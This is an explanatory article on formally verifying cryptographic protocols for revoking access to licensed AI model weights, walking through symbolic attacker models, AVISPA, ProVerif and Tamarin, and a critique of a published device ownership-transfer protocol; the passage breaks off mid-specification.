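# Formal verification of protocols that revoke access to transferred AI model weights

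## What would a protocol have to do to take back access to AI model weights?

An AI model's weights are a file of learned numbers that, with ordinary software, is enough to run the model. Revocation is the process by which the model's builder, who licenses the weights, tries to end someone else's ability to use that file. It can take the form of a cryptographic protocol, a fixed exchange of messages between computers that uses encryption, signatures and similar tools to reach a security goal. Formally verifying a protocol means proving, usually with the help of a program, that an attacker with stated powers cannot defeat that goal.

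Suppose a developer licenses its model weights to company A, which runs them on its own servers. After a year, the licence ends or passes to company B. During that year, a thief copies the weights from one of A's machines.

If the licence simply ends, the builder wants A to be unable to run the model from that day on, and would probably like some evidence of this. If the licence passes to B, the builder also has to ensure that B can run the weights, and B may have paid to be the only company that can. This requirement is called exclusive ownership, which means that while one party holds an object, no other party can use it. A has signed a contract and has a reputation to lose, and its servers will presumably answer the builder's messages. A thief has no contract with the builder and won't answer its messages, and the builder may not even know of the theft. Whatever stops the thief therefore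 has to work without the thief's help, for instance by making the stolen file useless on its own.

### Why closed weights now sit on customers' machines

Taking back access is easy while the weights stay on the builder's servers, because customers only send in questions and receive answers, and the builder can close their accounts. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) explains that people who hold the file can run the model locally, train it further and deploy it without depending on a central provider. The paper is about models that anyone may download, but the same applies to a closed model whose file has leaked. It also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to remove a model's safeguards against harmful behaviour. A builder that loses control of the file therefore loses control over those safeguards as well as licence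 fees.

Developers long avoided the problem by keeping their best models off customers' premises. Gemini 2.5 Pro, announced for on-premises use in 2025, was the first closed frontier model offered that way, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises use of their latest models. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that Anthropic's Claude models can now run in customers' own data centres through a product called AWS AI Factories. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

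The main reason is that some public bodies, regulated companies and firms in countries with strict data laws have to keep certain data on their own premises, so the model has to run there too. *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds a commercial reason. Companies increasingly adopt open models that they can run on their own hardware, and developers of closed models lose that business if they don't offer the same option.

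These products do not quite match the case of company A. In an AI Factory, the customer supplies space and power, while Amazon installs and operates the machines. Google's offer may be closer. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced a preview of Gemini Flash models for customers of the "connected" version, in which Google manages the software and the customer owns the hardware. The service's documentation refers to Google-managed hardware, however, so it is not entirely clear who controls what. The hardest case for the builder is a company that administers its own servers and holds the file outright, and some customers are asking for something close to this. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), an article on a specification called the Weight Custody Manifest, describes AI labs under pressure to hand valuable models to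 customers who insist on infrastructure they control. According to the article, the builder has no technical way to enforce the contract once the weights leave its data centre.

Encrypting the file is not enough, because a computer has to decrypt the weights to use them. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, explains that encryption protects customers' prompts on disk and on the network but not during processing, when they sit readable in memory. The same is true of weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine, meant to keep code and data from the machine's own operator even during processing. Attestation is signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running in a TEE, which lets a remote party check that software before sending it anything valuable. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected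 API documentation* lists both techniques as protection for model weights in use.

### Messages as terms

Much of the theory of objects that change owners comes from work on RFID tags, which are small chips attached to products. A reader can query a tag by radio, and the tag can store data and run simple protocols. *Secure Ownership and Ownership Transfer in RFID Systems* (van Deursen, Mauw and colleagues, 2009) presents a formal model for tags that pass along a supply chain from one company to the next. The basic parts of the model don't depend on radio and work equally well for a protocol about weights.

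The model belongs to symbolic analysis, which treats a message as a formal expression, or term, where a real network would carry a string of bits. The simplest terms are names, constants, keys and nonces. A nonce is a random value that a participant generates afresh for each run of the protocol. Nobody can guess it in advance, and a message that contains it cannot date from an earlier run. Function symbols build larger terms out of smaller ones:

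- pair(x, y) is the two terms x and y sent together;
- enc(m, k) is the message m encrypted with the key k;
- sign(m, s) is a signature on m made with the private signing key s, which anyone with the matching public key can check;
- h(m) is a hash of m, a short fingerprint from which nobody can recover m.

The attacker in this model is the Dolev-Yao intruder, which Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. It can read, block, alter and invent messages on the network, but it cannot break cryptography. A few deduction rules define exactly what it can derive from the terms it already has.

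| Rule | The intruder has | The intruder can derive |
|---|---|---|
| Pair | x and y | pair(x, y) |
| Unpair | pair(x, y) | x and y separately |
| Encrypt | m and k | enc(m, k) |
| Decrypt | enc(m, k) and k | m |
| Sign | m and s | sign(m, s) |
| Hash | m | h(m) |

The model has no rule for deriving m from enc(m, k) without k, recovering m from h(m), or producing a signature without the signing key. This assumption, called perfect cryptography, makes proofs short enough for a machine to find, but a proof in this model does not cover a weak cipher, a badly chosen key or a chip that leaks its key through its power consumption.

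The list of rules can also be incomplete. Many protocols for cheap tags use exclusive-or, a bitwise operation with its own algebraic laws. Van Deursen and colleagues broke one such protocol by exploiting how exclusive-or interacts with bit rotation. Their attacker never learned the secret key but still built a reply that the tag accepted. An analyst whose rules omitted the law relating these two operations would have missed the attack.

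Here is a derivation for the licensing case. The builder encrypts the weights W with a new key k, then encrypts k with a long-term key kA that only A and the builder hold, and sends both parts together. The intruder intercepts

pair(enc(W, k), enc(k, kA)).

Suppose the intruder has also stolen kA from one of A's servers. Three steps give it the weights:

1. Unpairing the message yields enc(W, k) and enc(k, kA).
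2. Decrypting enc(k, kA) with kA yields k.
3. Decrypting enc(W, k) with k yields W.

Without kA, the derivation stops at the first line. The intruder has two ciphertexts that it cannot decrypt, but it can keep them or send them to others. Company A has kA legitimately, and its software goes through the same three steps on the first day of the licence.

### Traces, secrecy and agreement

A protocol assigns each participant a role, such as builder or licensee. The role lists the messages an honest participant sends and expects to receive, and any changes it makes to its own memory. One execution of a role is called a run. A participant continues a run only if each message it receives has the expected form. Many runs can take place at once.

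van Deursen and colleagues describe the state of the whole system by five things: the runs in progress, the long-term memory of each participant, a buffer of messages sent, a buffer of messages ready to be read, and the set I of terms the intruder knows. The intruder stands between the two buffers and has four moves. It can deliver a message, deliver it and keep a copy, block it and keep a copy, or inject any message that it can derive from I. Dropping some of the moves gives a weaker attacker. With delivery alone the intruder is just a working network, and with delivery and copying it is a passive eavesdropper.

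A trace is one possible sequence of events in such a system, including the intruder's moves. It takes the system from a starting state s₀ through s₁, s₂ and so on, with each step following the rules. A security property is a statement about all traces. Any trace that violates the property is an attack, and it records what the attacker does at each step. There are usually infinitely many traces, so analysts use tools such as AVISPA, ProVerif and Tamarin, which search for one that violates the property or try to prove that none exists.

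A term m is secret if the intruder can never derive it. If Iⱼ is the intruder's knowledge in state sⱼ, and Iⱼ ⊢ m means that the rules allow m to be derived from Iⱼ, then secrecy requires Iⱼ ⊢ m to be false in every state of every trace. In the derivation above, secrecy of W fails as soon as the intruder has both the message and kA.

Agreement holds if, whenever one party finishes a run apparently with another, the other took part with the same data. To state this precisely, analysts add markers to the roles. One marker records that A is running the protocol with the builder on data d, and another records that the builder has finished with A on data d. In every trace, each "finished" marker must come after a matching "running" marker.

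An intruder can defeat a simple revocation protocol by replaying an old reply. The builder sends A the message "stop using licence 7", and A's software stops and returns a signed "stopped, licence 7", which the intruder records. The two sides later renew licence 7, and then the builder ends it again. This time the intruder blocks the order to stop and sends the builder the recorded reply. Because the signature is genuine, the builder concludes that A has stopped, but A never received the order and keeps using the weights in good faith.

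Agreement as just defined allows this, because A did once run the protocol with the same data. Analysts therefore often require the stricter injective agreement, in which each finished run has its own partner run. To fix the exchange, the builder can put a new nonce n in each order and require A to sign "stopped, licence 7, n". The old reply then no longer matches what the builder expects, and the intruder cannot make a new one without A's signing key.

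### What the intruder keeps and what an honest role gives up

The intruder's knowledge only grows. This can be checked rule by rule in the model of van Deursen and colleagues: copying or blocking a message adds it to I, delivering or injecting one leaves I as it was, and no rule takes anything out. So along any trace

I₀ ⊆ I₁ ⊆ I₂ ⊆ …

and whatever the intruder can derive at one point it can derive at every later point. An intruder that records the encrypted weights today and steals kA a year from now still gets W. Nor does it matter what the builder sends afterwards, because a message can only add to what the intruder knows.

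An honest role, by contrast, follows its program. It keeps its secrets, and its memory can shrink. In the tag model, a participant's long-term memory consists of variables, and when a role assigns a new value to a variable, the old value is gone from that memory. If the licensee's role contains the step "erase k", the licensee does not have k in the state after that step. The proof assumes this erasure because the model defines an honest role as one that follows its program.

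Anyone modelling the revocation of weights must therefore decide, before running any tool, whether to treat company A as honest or as controlled by the intruder. Van Deursen and colleagues allow for dishonest insiders by putting one participant wholly under the intruder's control. If A is treated as honest, it is assumed to keep its promise to erase the key. If A is under the intruder's control, kA is in I from the start, and the intruder can obtain W as soon as the builder delivers it.

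## What does AVISPA check, and what does its verdict "SAFE" mean?

AVISPA (Automated Validation of Internet Security Protocols and Applications) is a program that searches a protocol's traces for an attack. Research groups in Italy, Switzerland and France built it with Siemens. *The AVISPA Tool for the Automated Validation of Internet Security Protocols* (Armando, Basin and colleagues, 2005) describes it as a push-button tool. The analyst writes down the protocol and its goals, then picks one of four search programs, called back ends. If the back end finds an attack, it prints the trace. If it finishes without finding one, it prints SAFE. A 2012 protocol for devices that change owners relies on this verdict, which is narrower than the word suggests.

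### Describing a protocol in HLPSL

A simplified version of the exchange that ends company A's licence has two messages. The builder sends A a new nonce N as its order to stop, and A returns a signature on "stopped" and N. This is a challenge-response exchange, in which one party shows that it is taking part by responding to the other's nonce. The simplified version leaves out the licence number, which matters later.

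AVISPA's input language is the High-Level Protocol Specification Language (HLPSL). According to AVISPA's *HLPSL Tutorial* (2006), the analyst writes one role for each kind of participant. A role has a list of transitions and a state variable, a number that records how far the participant has got in the protocol. Each transition is written as a trigger, followed by an arrow and the actions the participant then takes.

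```
% role of the builder
1. State = 0 /\ RCV(start)
   =|> State' := 1 /\ N' := new() /\ SND(N')
2. State = 1 /\ RCV({stopped.N}_inv(Ka))
   =|> State' := 2 /\ request(Bld,A,stop,N)

% role of the licensee
1. State = 0 /\ RCV(N')
   =|> State' := 1 /\ SND({stopped.N'}_inv(Ka))
       /\ witness(A,Bld,stop,N')
```

Names that start with a capital letter are variables. Bld is the builder's name, Ka is A's public key, and `{...}_inv(Ka)` is a signature made with the matching private key. A prime marks a new value, so `RCV(N')` accepts any term and stores it in N. The builder's second transition has no prime on N, so it accepts only a reply that contains the nonce the builder sent.

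The witness and request events send no messages, and the intruder cannot see them. They are HLPSL's version of the "running" and "finished" markers used to define agreement. *Protocol Security Verification Tutorial* (Mödersheim, 2018) defines a state as an attack if the builder has issued `request(bld, a, stop, n)` for an honest agent `a`, and `a` has never issued `witness(a, bld, stop, n)`. For injective agreement, two separate requests for the same value also count as an attack.

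To check secrecy, the analyst adds an event to the roles, written in slightly simplified form as secret(W, {A, Bld}). A state is an attack if the intruder can derive W and is not in the named group. Membership in the group does not expire, so if A still has W after its licence ends, the goal still holds.

Finally, the analyst lists the sessions to examine and what the intruder has at the start:

```
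session(bld, a, ka)
session(i, a, ka)
intruder_knowledge = {bld, a, ka, ki, inv(ki), stopped}
```

The constant i is the intruder. In the second session it acts under its own name, as another developer whose model A also licenses.

### How the search finds an attack

A translator turns the HLPSL text into a lower-level language called the Intermediate Format. The result consists of an initial state, rules for moving from one state to the next, and a description of the states that count as attacks. The back end then has to find out whether any attack state is reachable. In the example, one is:

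1. The builder sends the nonce n1, and the intruder intercepts it.
2. The intruder sends n1 to A as its own order to stop.
3. A stops running the intruder's model, signs "stopped, n1" and issues witness(a, i, stop, n1).
4. The intruder passes the signature to the builder, which accepts it and issues request(bld, a, stop, n1).

There is no matching witness(a, bld, stop, n1). The builder now believes that A has stopped using its weights, but A has stopped using somebody else's. To repair the protocol, A can include the builder's name in what it signs. A licence number would help only if no two builders used the same one.

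The On-the-Fly Model-Checker (OFMC) builds the tree of reachable states only as far as the search needs it, but the tree can still branch infinitely at a single step. A accepts any term as a nonce, so the intruder could send n1, its own name, a pair of names, a pair of pairs and so on. Mödersheim, who wrote OFMC, explains that it avoids this with a technique called the lazy intruder. The search puts a variable x in place of the message and records the condition that the intruder can derive x from what it has at that point. A's reply is then a signature on "stopped, x", while the builder is waiting for a signature on "stopped, n1". The intruder cannot make that signature without A's private key, but A's reply matches it if x = n1. The intruder can derive n1, because the builder sent it unencrypted, so the condition holds and the attack is real.

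With the repair, A's reply to the intruder contains the name i, but the builder expects bld. No value of x makes the two equal, so OFMC abandons that branch. It reports SAFE once it has abandoned every branch.

The Constraint-Logic-based Attack Searcher (CL-AtSe) solves the same kind of conditions but does more to simplify the problem. It can sometimes determine the origin of a message before the search starts (AVISPA, 2006, release notice for version 1.1). In the example, only A's role can produce A's signature, so the search doesn't need to consider other sources.

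The SAT-based Model-Checker (SATMC) fixes a maximum number of steps and describes all traces of that length in one large logical formula. Each variable is true or false and stands for a statement such as "the intruder has n1 after step 2". The formula also requires that one of the states is an attack. SATMC then runs a SAT solver, a general program that searches for values that make such a formula true, and translates any solution back into a trace.

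TA4SP, the fourth back end, computes a set that contains every term the intruder could derive over any number of sessions. The set is usually infinite, so TA4SP describes it with a tree automaton, a finite machine that recognises terms by their structure. If W is outside the set, W is secret however many sessions take place. But the set may also contain terms that the intruder cannot derive, so finding W in it does not prove a leak. To confirm a leak, TA4SP can compute a second, smaller set of terms that the intruder definitely can derive. TA4SP handles only secrecy, so it cannot check the agreement goal in the example.

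Armando and colleagues tested AVISPA on 112 security problems from 33 protocols, many of them internet standards. With an hour of computing time for each problem, OFMC completed 110, CL-AtSe 78 and SATMC 72. AVISPA found previously unknown attacks, including one on H.530, a protocol from Siemens. TA4SP established secrecy for seven of the protocols in a few minutes.

Verdicts can depend on the back end and its version. Aciobanitei, Guinea and Pura (2018), in *AVISPA versus AVANTSSAR in the Model Checking of Secure Communication Protocols*, ran 29 protocols through AVISPA and its successor, AVANTSSAR. The 2006 and 2012 versions of OFMC each reported eight protocols as unsafe, which the paper treats as the same result, but its tables show only three protocols on both lists. The two platforms use different translators, which may explain some of the disagreement.

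### What SAFE covers

In the lecture slides *Security Models*, Lafourcade (2020) defines OFMC's SAFE as security for bounded sessions. A fuller definition is that no trace of the listed sessions violates a stated goal, given the listed intruder knowledge and the model's deduction rules. Changing any of these conditions can change the verdict on the two-message example.

If the analyst lists only session(bld, a, ka), AVISPA reports the flawed protocol as SAFE, because the attack needs a second developer. The replay described in the previous section also needs two runs of the builder, so AVISPA cannot find it in a specification with one session. If the analyst adds inv(ka) to the intruder's knowledge, to represent a thief who has copied A's signing key, even the repaired protocol fails.

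The translator can also assume that every participant checks the type of what it receives. If the analyst changes the builder's role to expect a signature on "stopped, bld, n1" but leaves A's role as it was, the intruder can send A the pair "bld, n1" in place of a nonce. A's signature then has exactly the form the builder expects. The typed model excludes this attack, which is justified only if A's real software would reject the pair.

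The verdict also depends on which algebraic laws the model includes. Lafourcade's slides describe a key-exchange protocol that OFMC finds SAFE when the model includes the laws of exclusive-or. An attack appears when the model also includes a law under which encrypting x ⊕ y gives the same result as combining the encryptions of x and y.

The goals are probably the most important condition for revocation. W does not appear anywhere in the example, and the goal covers only whether A really sent this reply to this builder. The repaired protocol would therefore still be SAFE if A signed "stopped" and then kept decrypting the weights and answering queries with them.

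Published papers vary in how carefully they word the result. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026), a paper on messages in electrical substations, is fairly careful and limits its SAFE verdict to the specified goals and the attacker model considered. *Secure Long-Range Autonomous Valet Parking* (2026) states that the output is SAFE "if the protocol is secure", which leaves out every condition above.

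### Why the number of sessions is usually bounded

With a fixed number of sessions, finding an attack is NP-complete, a 2001 result described in Delaune's survey *Formal Verification of Security Protocols* (2026). A proposed attack is therefore quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In practice, according to Lafourcade, tools of this kind can handle three or four sessions.

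Without a bound, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer for every protocol. Mödersheim proves this using Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no program can solve for every input. The puzzle starts with a list of pairs of strings, such as (1, 101), (10, 00) and (011, 11). The goal is to find a sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, whose first strings join to form the same string as their second strings. Here, taking pairs 1, 3, 2 and 3 in that order works because both sides spell 101110011.

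Mödersheim then turns any such list into a protocol. The intruder sends a sequence of numbers, and the honest participants assemble the two strings, one pair per session. If the strings match, the participants release a secret. The intruder gets the secret exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a program that could decide whether any protocol keeps its secret could also solve every puzzle. The number of sessions must be unlimited because a solution can be arbitrarily long. Delaune adds that even if the length of messages is limited, no program can decide this for every protocol if participants can generate nonces.

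A bounded search is still good at finding mistakes. The attack on the example needs two sessions, and so does the best-known attack in the field, on the Needham-Schroeder protocol. Gavin Lowe found that flaw 18 years after the protocol appeared in 1978. But a licensing service would handle thousands of customers and renewals, and a SAFE verdict for three sessions does not rule out an attack that needs four.

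### Specifications that pass because they cannot run

A protocol that never starts cannot violate secrecy or agreement, so AVISPA can report it as safe. *A Short SPAN+AVISPA Tutorial* (Genet, 2015) gives an example in which A sends a nonce encrypted and B sends it back unencrypted. The nonce is not secret, yet AVISPA reports the protocol as safe. Because of a missing prime in the specification, B waits for a message containing a nonce it is assumed to know already, so it never accepts the first message and never sends the second.

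In Genet's other example, the Needham-Schroeder protocol, one role lists two keys in the wrong order, so no honest run can finish, and AVISPA reports the protocol as safe. When the order is corrected, AVISPA finds the well-known attack.

The same thing could easily happen while repairing the revocation protocol. Suppose the analyst adds the builder's name to A's signature but forgets to change the message that the builder expects. The builder then rejects every reply, so the request event never occurs and the verdict changes from UNSAFE to SAFE, as the analyst hoped it would.

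An executability check guards against this by confirming that at least one trace reaches the end of the protocol. Genet uses SPAN, a simulator for AVISPA specifications, which shows the faulty examples getting stuck. OFMC also has a simpler input language whose translator rejects a role that would have to send something it cannot construct. In Tamarin, the analyst can state executability as a separate property, and Tamarin's release notes list a warning for a rule that needs a fact no other rule produces. For revocation, the trace should include A receiving the weights and running them, the order to stop, and the builder accepting the reply. If the builder can never accept the reply, every claim about what happens after revocation is vacuously true, because no trace gets that far.

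### ProVerif and Tamarin

Delaune names ProVerif and Tamarin as the two main tools for an unbounded number of sessions. Neither escapes undecidability, so either may run forever.

ProVerif translates a protocol into Horn clauses, which are rules of the form "if the attacker has these terms, it can get that one". In the example, A's role becomes the clause "if the attacker has x, it can get A's signature on 'stopped, x'". ProVerif can use a clause any number of times, so it covers every session at once. It may report false attacks, but when it proves a property, the property holds in the model.

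The approximation can produce false attacks when a protocol's state changes. Suppose A's software answers queries only while a licence is active. Once the clauses have derived that the licence is active, that fact remains available even after revocation. ProVerif may then report an attack in which A uses a revoked licence. Researchers have reduced this problem with the extensions StatVerif (2011) and GSVerif (2018), and with a large revision of ProVerif in 2022. *ProVerif with Lemmas, Induction, Fast Subsumption, and Much More* describes that revision, which adds natural numbers, which can serve as counters, and queries about the order of events.

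Tamarin represents the system's state as a collection of facts, and each protocol step as a rule that replaces some facts with others. A rule consumes the linear facts it uses, while persistent facts remain (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *MASTA*). If "A has an active licence" is a linear fact, the revocation step can remove it, and no later step can use it. Properties in Tamarin refer to points in time, so an analyst can directly require that no use event follows a revocation event.

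| | AVISPA | ProVerif | Tamarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | The listed ones, except in TA4SP | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| Changing state | Variables in each role | Approximated, with better support since 2022 | Rules add and remove facts |
| Order in time | User-defined goals in version 1.1 are non-temporal | Temporal queries since 2022 | Time points in properties |
| Possible results | SAFE, an attack, or no answer | Proof, an attack, "cannot be proved", or no end | Proof, an attack, or no end |

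Revocation needs all three features in the table because it changes the state of a licence, concerns what happens before and after a particular moment, and has to work for any number of customers. Tamarin is therefore the most natural choice of the three tools, and researchers have already used it on revocation by trusted components, but it often needs more human help. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained with reinforcement learning to guide Tamarin's search. On 16 case studies, the system found more proofs automatically than the standard search did.

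The tools can also contain mistakes. Delaune reports that researchers recently found an error in one of Tamarin's optimisations for exclusive-or, which meant some of its proofs could be wrong. With the optimisation switched off, many analyses never finished, and the developers had to revise the procedure.

### Which tools are still maintained

AVISPA appears to be unmaintained. Version 1.1 came out on 30 June 2006, and Aciobanitei and colleagues were still using it in 2018. It is now available from IRISA's *a Security Protocol ANimator for AVISPA* page as a virtual machine that, according to Genet, runs a 2010 edition of Ubuntu. Genet also warns that SATMC and TA4SP do not fully work in this version. AVANTSSAR did not include TA4SP.

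People still use AVISPA. The substation and valet-parking papers both date from August 2026, and *Addressing Network Packet-based Cheats in Multiplayer Games* (2025) uses AVISPA to check a defence against cheating. The substation paper reports SAFE from OFMC and CL-AtSe, the two back ends that still work in Genet's version. Two such verdicts are not fully independent, because both back ends read the same translated specification and a missing prime would affect both results.

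ProVerif has named maintainers, and researchers actively use it. Blanchet, Smyth and colleagues (2023), in *ProVerif 2.05*, document a version from October 2023, and Delaune describes a 2026 extension for exclusive-or. Cheval, Cortier and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneously Proving Privacy and Verifiability*, use ProVerif for internet voting. Tamarin is also under active development. Helmholtz's *Tamarin Prover* page, in a directory of research software, lists 78 contributors, code changes as recent as March 2026, and users including Apple, Amazon and Intel. In 2025, researchers using Tamarin found attacks on SPDM, a standard for hardware attestation.

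### Specifications written by language models

Writing a model for any of these tools takes expertise, and several groups are now trying to automate it. MASTA, a system by Xiao and colleagues, uses three language-model agents to turn an ordinary description of a protocol into a Tamarin model. One writes the rules, another writes the security properties, and a third reads Tamarin's output and decides which agent should fix each problem. After each new rule, Tamarin checks that an honest run can still finish.

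The researchers tested it on 10 protocols and 139 altered versions, 38 of which contained a deliberate flaw. They compared it with three general coding agents, scoring each from 0 to 1.

| System | Message flow matches expert model | Properties match | Verdicts match | Flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.829 | 0.699 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.762 | 0.430 | 0.526 | 0.866 |
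| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 0.724 | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.753 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.961 |

The perfect score for detecting flaws is less impressive than it looks, because a flaw counts as detected if Tamarin refutes at least one of the properties that should fail. A model in which every property failed would also score 1.000. The score for matching verdicts is more informative, and MASTA reaches only 0.567 on it, slightly below Claude Code. When the generated model and the expert's model both yield a proof, this score gives the generated model less credit if its proof has fewer steps, because a very short proof may mean that the protocol never ran.

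*Confidence-Guided Protocol IR for LLM-Aided Security Protocol Modeling* (2026) identifies capturing the protocol's meaning as the main difficulty, ahead of producing correct syntax. Its system therefore has the language model first write a structured summary of the participants, messages, origin of each value, goals, and keys an attacker may have stolen. A human expert reviews the summary before the system generates any Tamarin code.

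## What did AVISPA establish about a device that is sold or stolen?

*Ownership Authentication Transfer Protocol for Ubiquitous Computing Devices* (Pradeep and Singh, 2018; first posted in 2012) proposes a protocol meant to end the seller's access to a used device, such as a phone or laptop. A builder would like the same guarantee when a licence to its weights passes from one company to another. At best, AVISPA's result shows that in a single sale between two honest people, both are dealing with the real server. This is much narrower than the paper's claims that after the sale the old owner cannot use the device "at any cost", that a thief cannot use it either, and that AVISPA found the protocol safe.

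### Six messages between two owners and a server

A central key server stores the credentials of each device's owner. The old owner (A) and the new owner (B) meet in person and send all their messages through the device being sold. Below, `{m}_K` is the message m encrypted with the key K. P is the server's public key, so anyone can encrypt with P, but only the server can decrypt the result.

1. Old owner to server: `{ID_A, PW_A, N_A, OTR}_P`. The old owner sends a user name, a password, a new nonce and an ownership transfer request. The request is itself a ciphertext, `{ID_A, ID_B, N_B}_P`, which names the new owner and contains the new owner's nonce.
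2. Server to old owner: `Ticket`. This acknowledges the request. The old owner then hands over the device, with the ticket stored on it.
3. New owner to server: `{ID_B, Ticket, N_B}_P`.
4. Server to new owner: `{OTC}_N_A`. The ownership transfer confirmation contains the payment details. The server encrypts it with the old owner's nonce, so the new owner has to hand the device back.
5. Old owner to server: `{OTC}_P`. By decrypting the confirmation and returning it, the old owner agrees to the sale.
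6. Server to new owner: `{TempID}_N_B`. The new owner receives a temporary identity, and the transfer is complete.

The server also deletes the old owner's credentials and saves the new owner's. Pradeep and Singh say this happens once the old owner has introduced the new one, but they don't tie it to a particular message.

If the process stops halfway, neither person is supposed to be able to use the device. This protects both of them against a half-finished sale, but it also lets an attacker leave them with a useless device by blocking message 6. AVISPA would not report this as an attack. *A High-Level Protocol Specification Language for Industrial Security-Sensitive Protocols*, in which Chevalier, Compagna and colleagues (2004) present their language HLPSL, focuses on safety properties. These forbid bad events but don't require the protocol to finish.

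### The published specification

Pradeep and Singh print their whole HLPSL specification. It has seven transitions:

| Role | Waits for | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Old owner | `start` | `{Ida.Pwa.Otr.Na'}_Kcks` |
| Server | `{Ida.Pwa.Otr.Na'}_Kcks` | `T` |
| New owner | `T` | `{Idb.T.Nb'}_Kcks` |
| Server | `{Idb.T.Nb'}_Kcks` | `{Otc}_Na` |
| Old owner | `{Otc}_Na` | `{Otc}_Kcks` |
| Server | `{Otc}_Kcks` | `{Tempid}_Nb` |
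| New owner | `{Tempid}_Nb` | nothing |

The observations below come from checking the printed specification against the published rules of HLPSL, without running AVISPA again. The printed specification may also differ from the one Pradeep and Singh ran, since it has three roles and their discussion mentions a "fifth and final" specification with two, a device and a server.

The specification has two goals, both for authentication. In one, the old owner issues `request(UA,C,usera_server_na,Na')`, where UA is the old owner and C is the server. The participant named first in a request event relies on the other, so this goal covers whether the old owner is talking to the real server. The other goal does the same for the new owner. Because the server never issues a request event, neither goal covers whether the server is dealing with the real owners, even though a thief would try to deceive the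 server.

Both goals are plausible. The old owner sends the nonce Na only inside a message encrypted for the server. The intruder doesn't have the server's private key, so it cannot obtain Na or produce `{Otc}_Na`. When `{Otc}_Na` arrives, the server must have made it. The same argument applies to the new owner's nonce.

There is no secrecy goal, so the intruder could learn the password or the temporary identity without AVISPA reporting an attack.

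AVISPA checked a single session, `session(a,b,c,ks)`, in which a is the old owner, b is the server and c is the new owner. The intruder controls the network but has no account and never acts as buyer or seller. The standard example in AVISPA's tutorial has three sessions, and the intruder is a legitimate participant in two of them.

A more basic problem is that the user names, password, transfer request, ticket, confirmation and temporary identity in the messages are all local variables that no role ever sets. In HLPSL, the session usually passes a shared password to both roles, but here each role has its own unset copy. The variables also have no primes in the patterns for incoming messages, so the new owner, for instance, must already have the temporary identity before receiving it.

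The effect depends on what the translator puts in an unset variable. If the two copies of the ticket differ, the new owner never accepts it and the run stops, so the verdict is meaningless, as in Genet's examples of protocols that cannot start. If the translator uses one placeholder for all unset variables, the messages match and the run can continue, but the password and the ticket are then the same constant. The server sends the ticket unencrypted, so the intruder also learns the password, yet no goal fails. Pradeep and Singh include a screenshot of a simulated run, so some messages probably got through.

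The printed specification also puts both request events on the wrong side of the transition arrow. They are on the left, among the conditions, but according to Chevalier and colleagues, a goal event becomes true when it appears on the right, among the actions. If the specification is read literally, the old owner waits for an event that nothing else can produce and never confirms the sale. The translator may have treated the events as actions anyway, but the printed text alone doesn't establish that either one ever occurred.

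Other oddities are harmless. For example, the server and the new owner share the same channel variables, which makes no difference because the Dolev-Yao intruder carries every message.

Finally, nobody in the model uses the device. The old owner's role ends after message 5 and the new owner's after message 6. No variable records which credentials the server accepts, so the model also omits the deletion of old credentials.

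### The claims beside the verdict

SAFE covers only what is in the specification, and each of Pradeep and Singh's claims needs something that is missing from it.

| Claim | What a model would need | What the specification has |
|---|---|---|
| The old owner cannot use the device after the sale | A use event, and an old owner under the intruder's control | No use event, and an honest old owner |
| A thief cannot use the device | An intruder with the data stored on the device, and a goal about use | An outsider on the network, and no goal about use |
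| Nobody can use the device if the transfer is incomplete | A record of the credentials accepted at each step | No such record |
| An intruder cannot impersonate an owner | Request events issued by the server | Request events issued only by the owners |

### Using someone else's ticket

Pradeep and Singh consider an intruder that relays messages between the device and the server. They conclude that the intruder is harmless because it cannot read the messages, but the ticket is useful even to an intruder that cannot read it.

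In the written description, the server encrypts the ticket with its own public key, while in the HLPSL it sends a bare `T`. In both versions an intruder can copy the whole ticket and send it on. Suppose the intruder also has the new owner's user name, which is not normally a secret:

1. The old owner sends message 1, and the server answers with the ticket. The intruder copies it.
2. The intruder chooses its own nonce n and sends `{ID_B, Ticket, n}_P` before the new owner's message arrives.
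3. The server accepts n as the new owner's nonce and sends the confirmation, which the old owner returns.
4. The server sends `{TempID}_n`, and the intruder decrypts it.

The intruder now has the temporary identity meant for the new owner. In a real sale, the old owner might notice that the confirmation came before the new owner had done anything, but the old owner's role in the specification doesn't check for this. The trace violates neither goal, because the old owner really was dealing with the server, and the new owner never finishes, so there is no request event to check.

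A thief may not need to watch the network, because a device stolen just after message 2 already stores the ticket. If the device still holds N_A, the thief can also decrypt the confirmation and send message 5.

The server could stop the network attack by rejecting any message 3 whose nonce differs from the N_B in message 1's transfer request. Pradeep and Singh put N_B in the request but never mention this check. In the HLPSL model, the request is a single variable with no visible contents, and the prime on `Nb'` lets the server accept any nonce. To add the check, an analyst would write the request out as `{Ida.Idb.Nb'}_Kcks` where the server receives message 1, and remove the prime from `Nb'` where it receives message 3.

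### Modelling a dishonest old owner

Comparing nonces does not stop an old owner who wants to keep access. The old owner needs N_B to write the request, and the server later encrypts the temporary identity with N_B. The old owner can therefore let the sale go through, copy message 6 from the network and decrypt it. Both owners then have the temporary identity, and the new owner has no reason to suspect anything.

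For AVISPA to examine this case, the specification needs a use event and a session in which the intruder is the old owner. Suppose the server keeps the credential it currently accepts in a variable `Cred`, which starts as the old owner's password. The main changes would be:

```
% server: complete the transfer
3. State = 7 /\ RCV({Otc}_Kcks)
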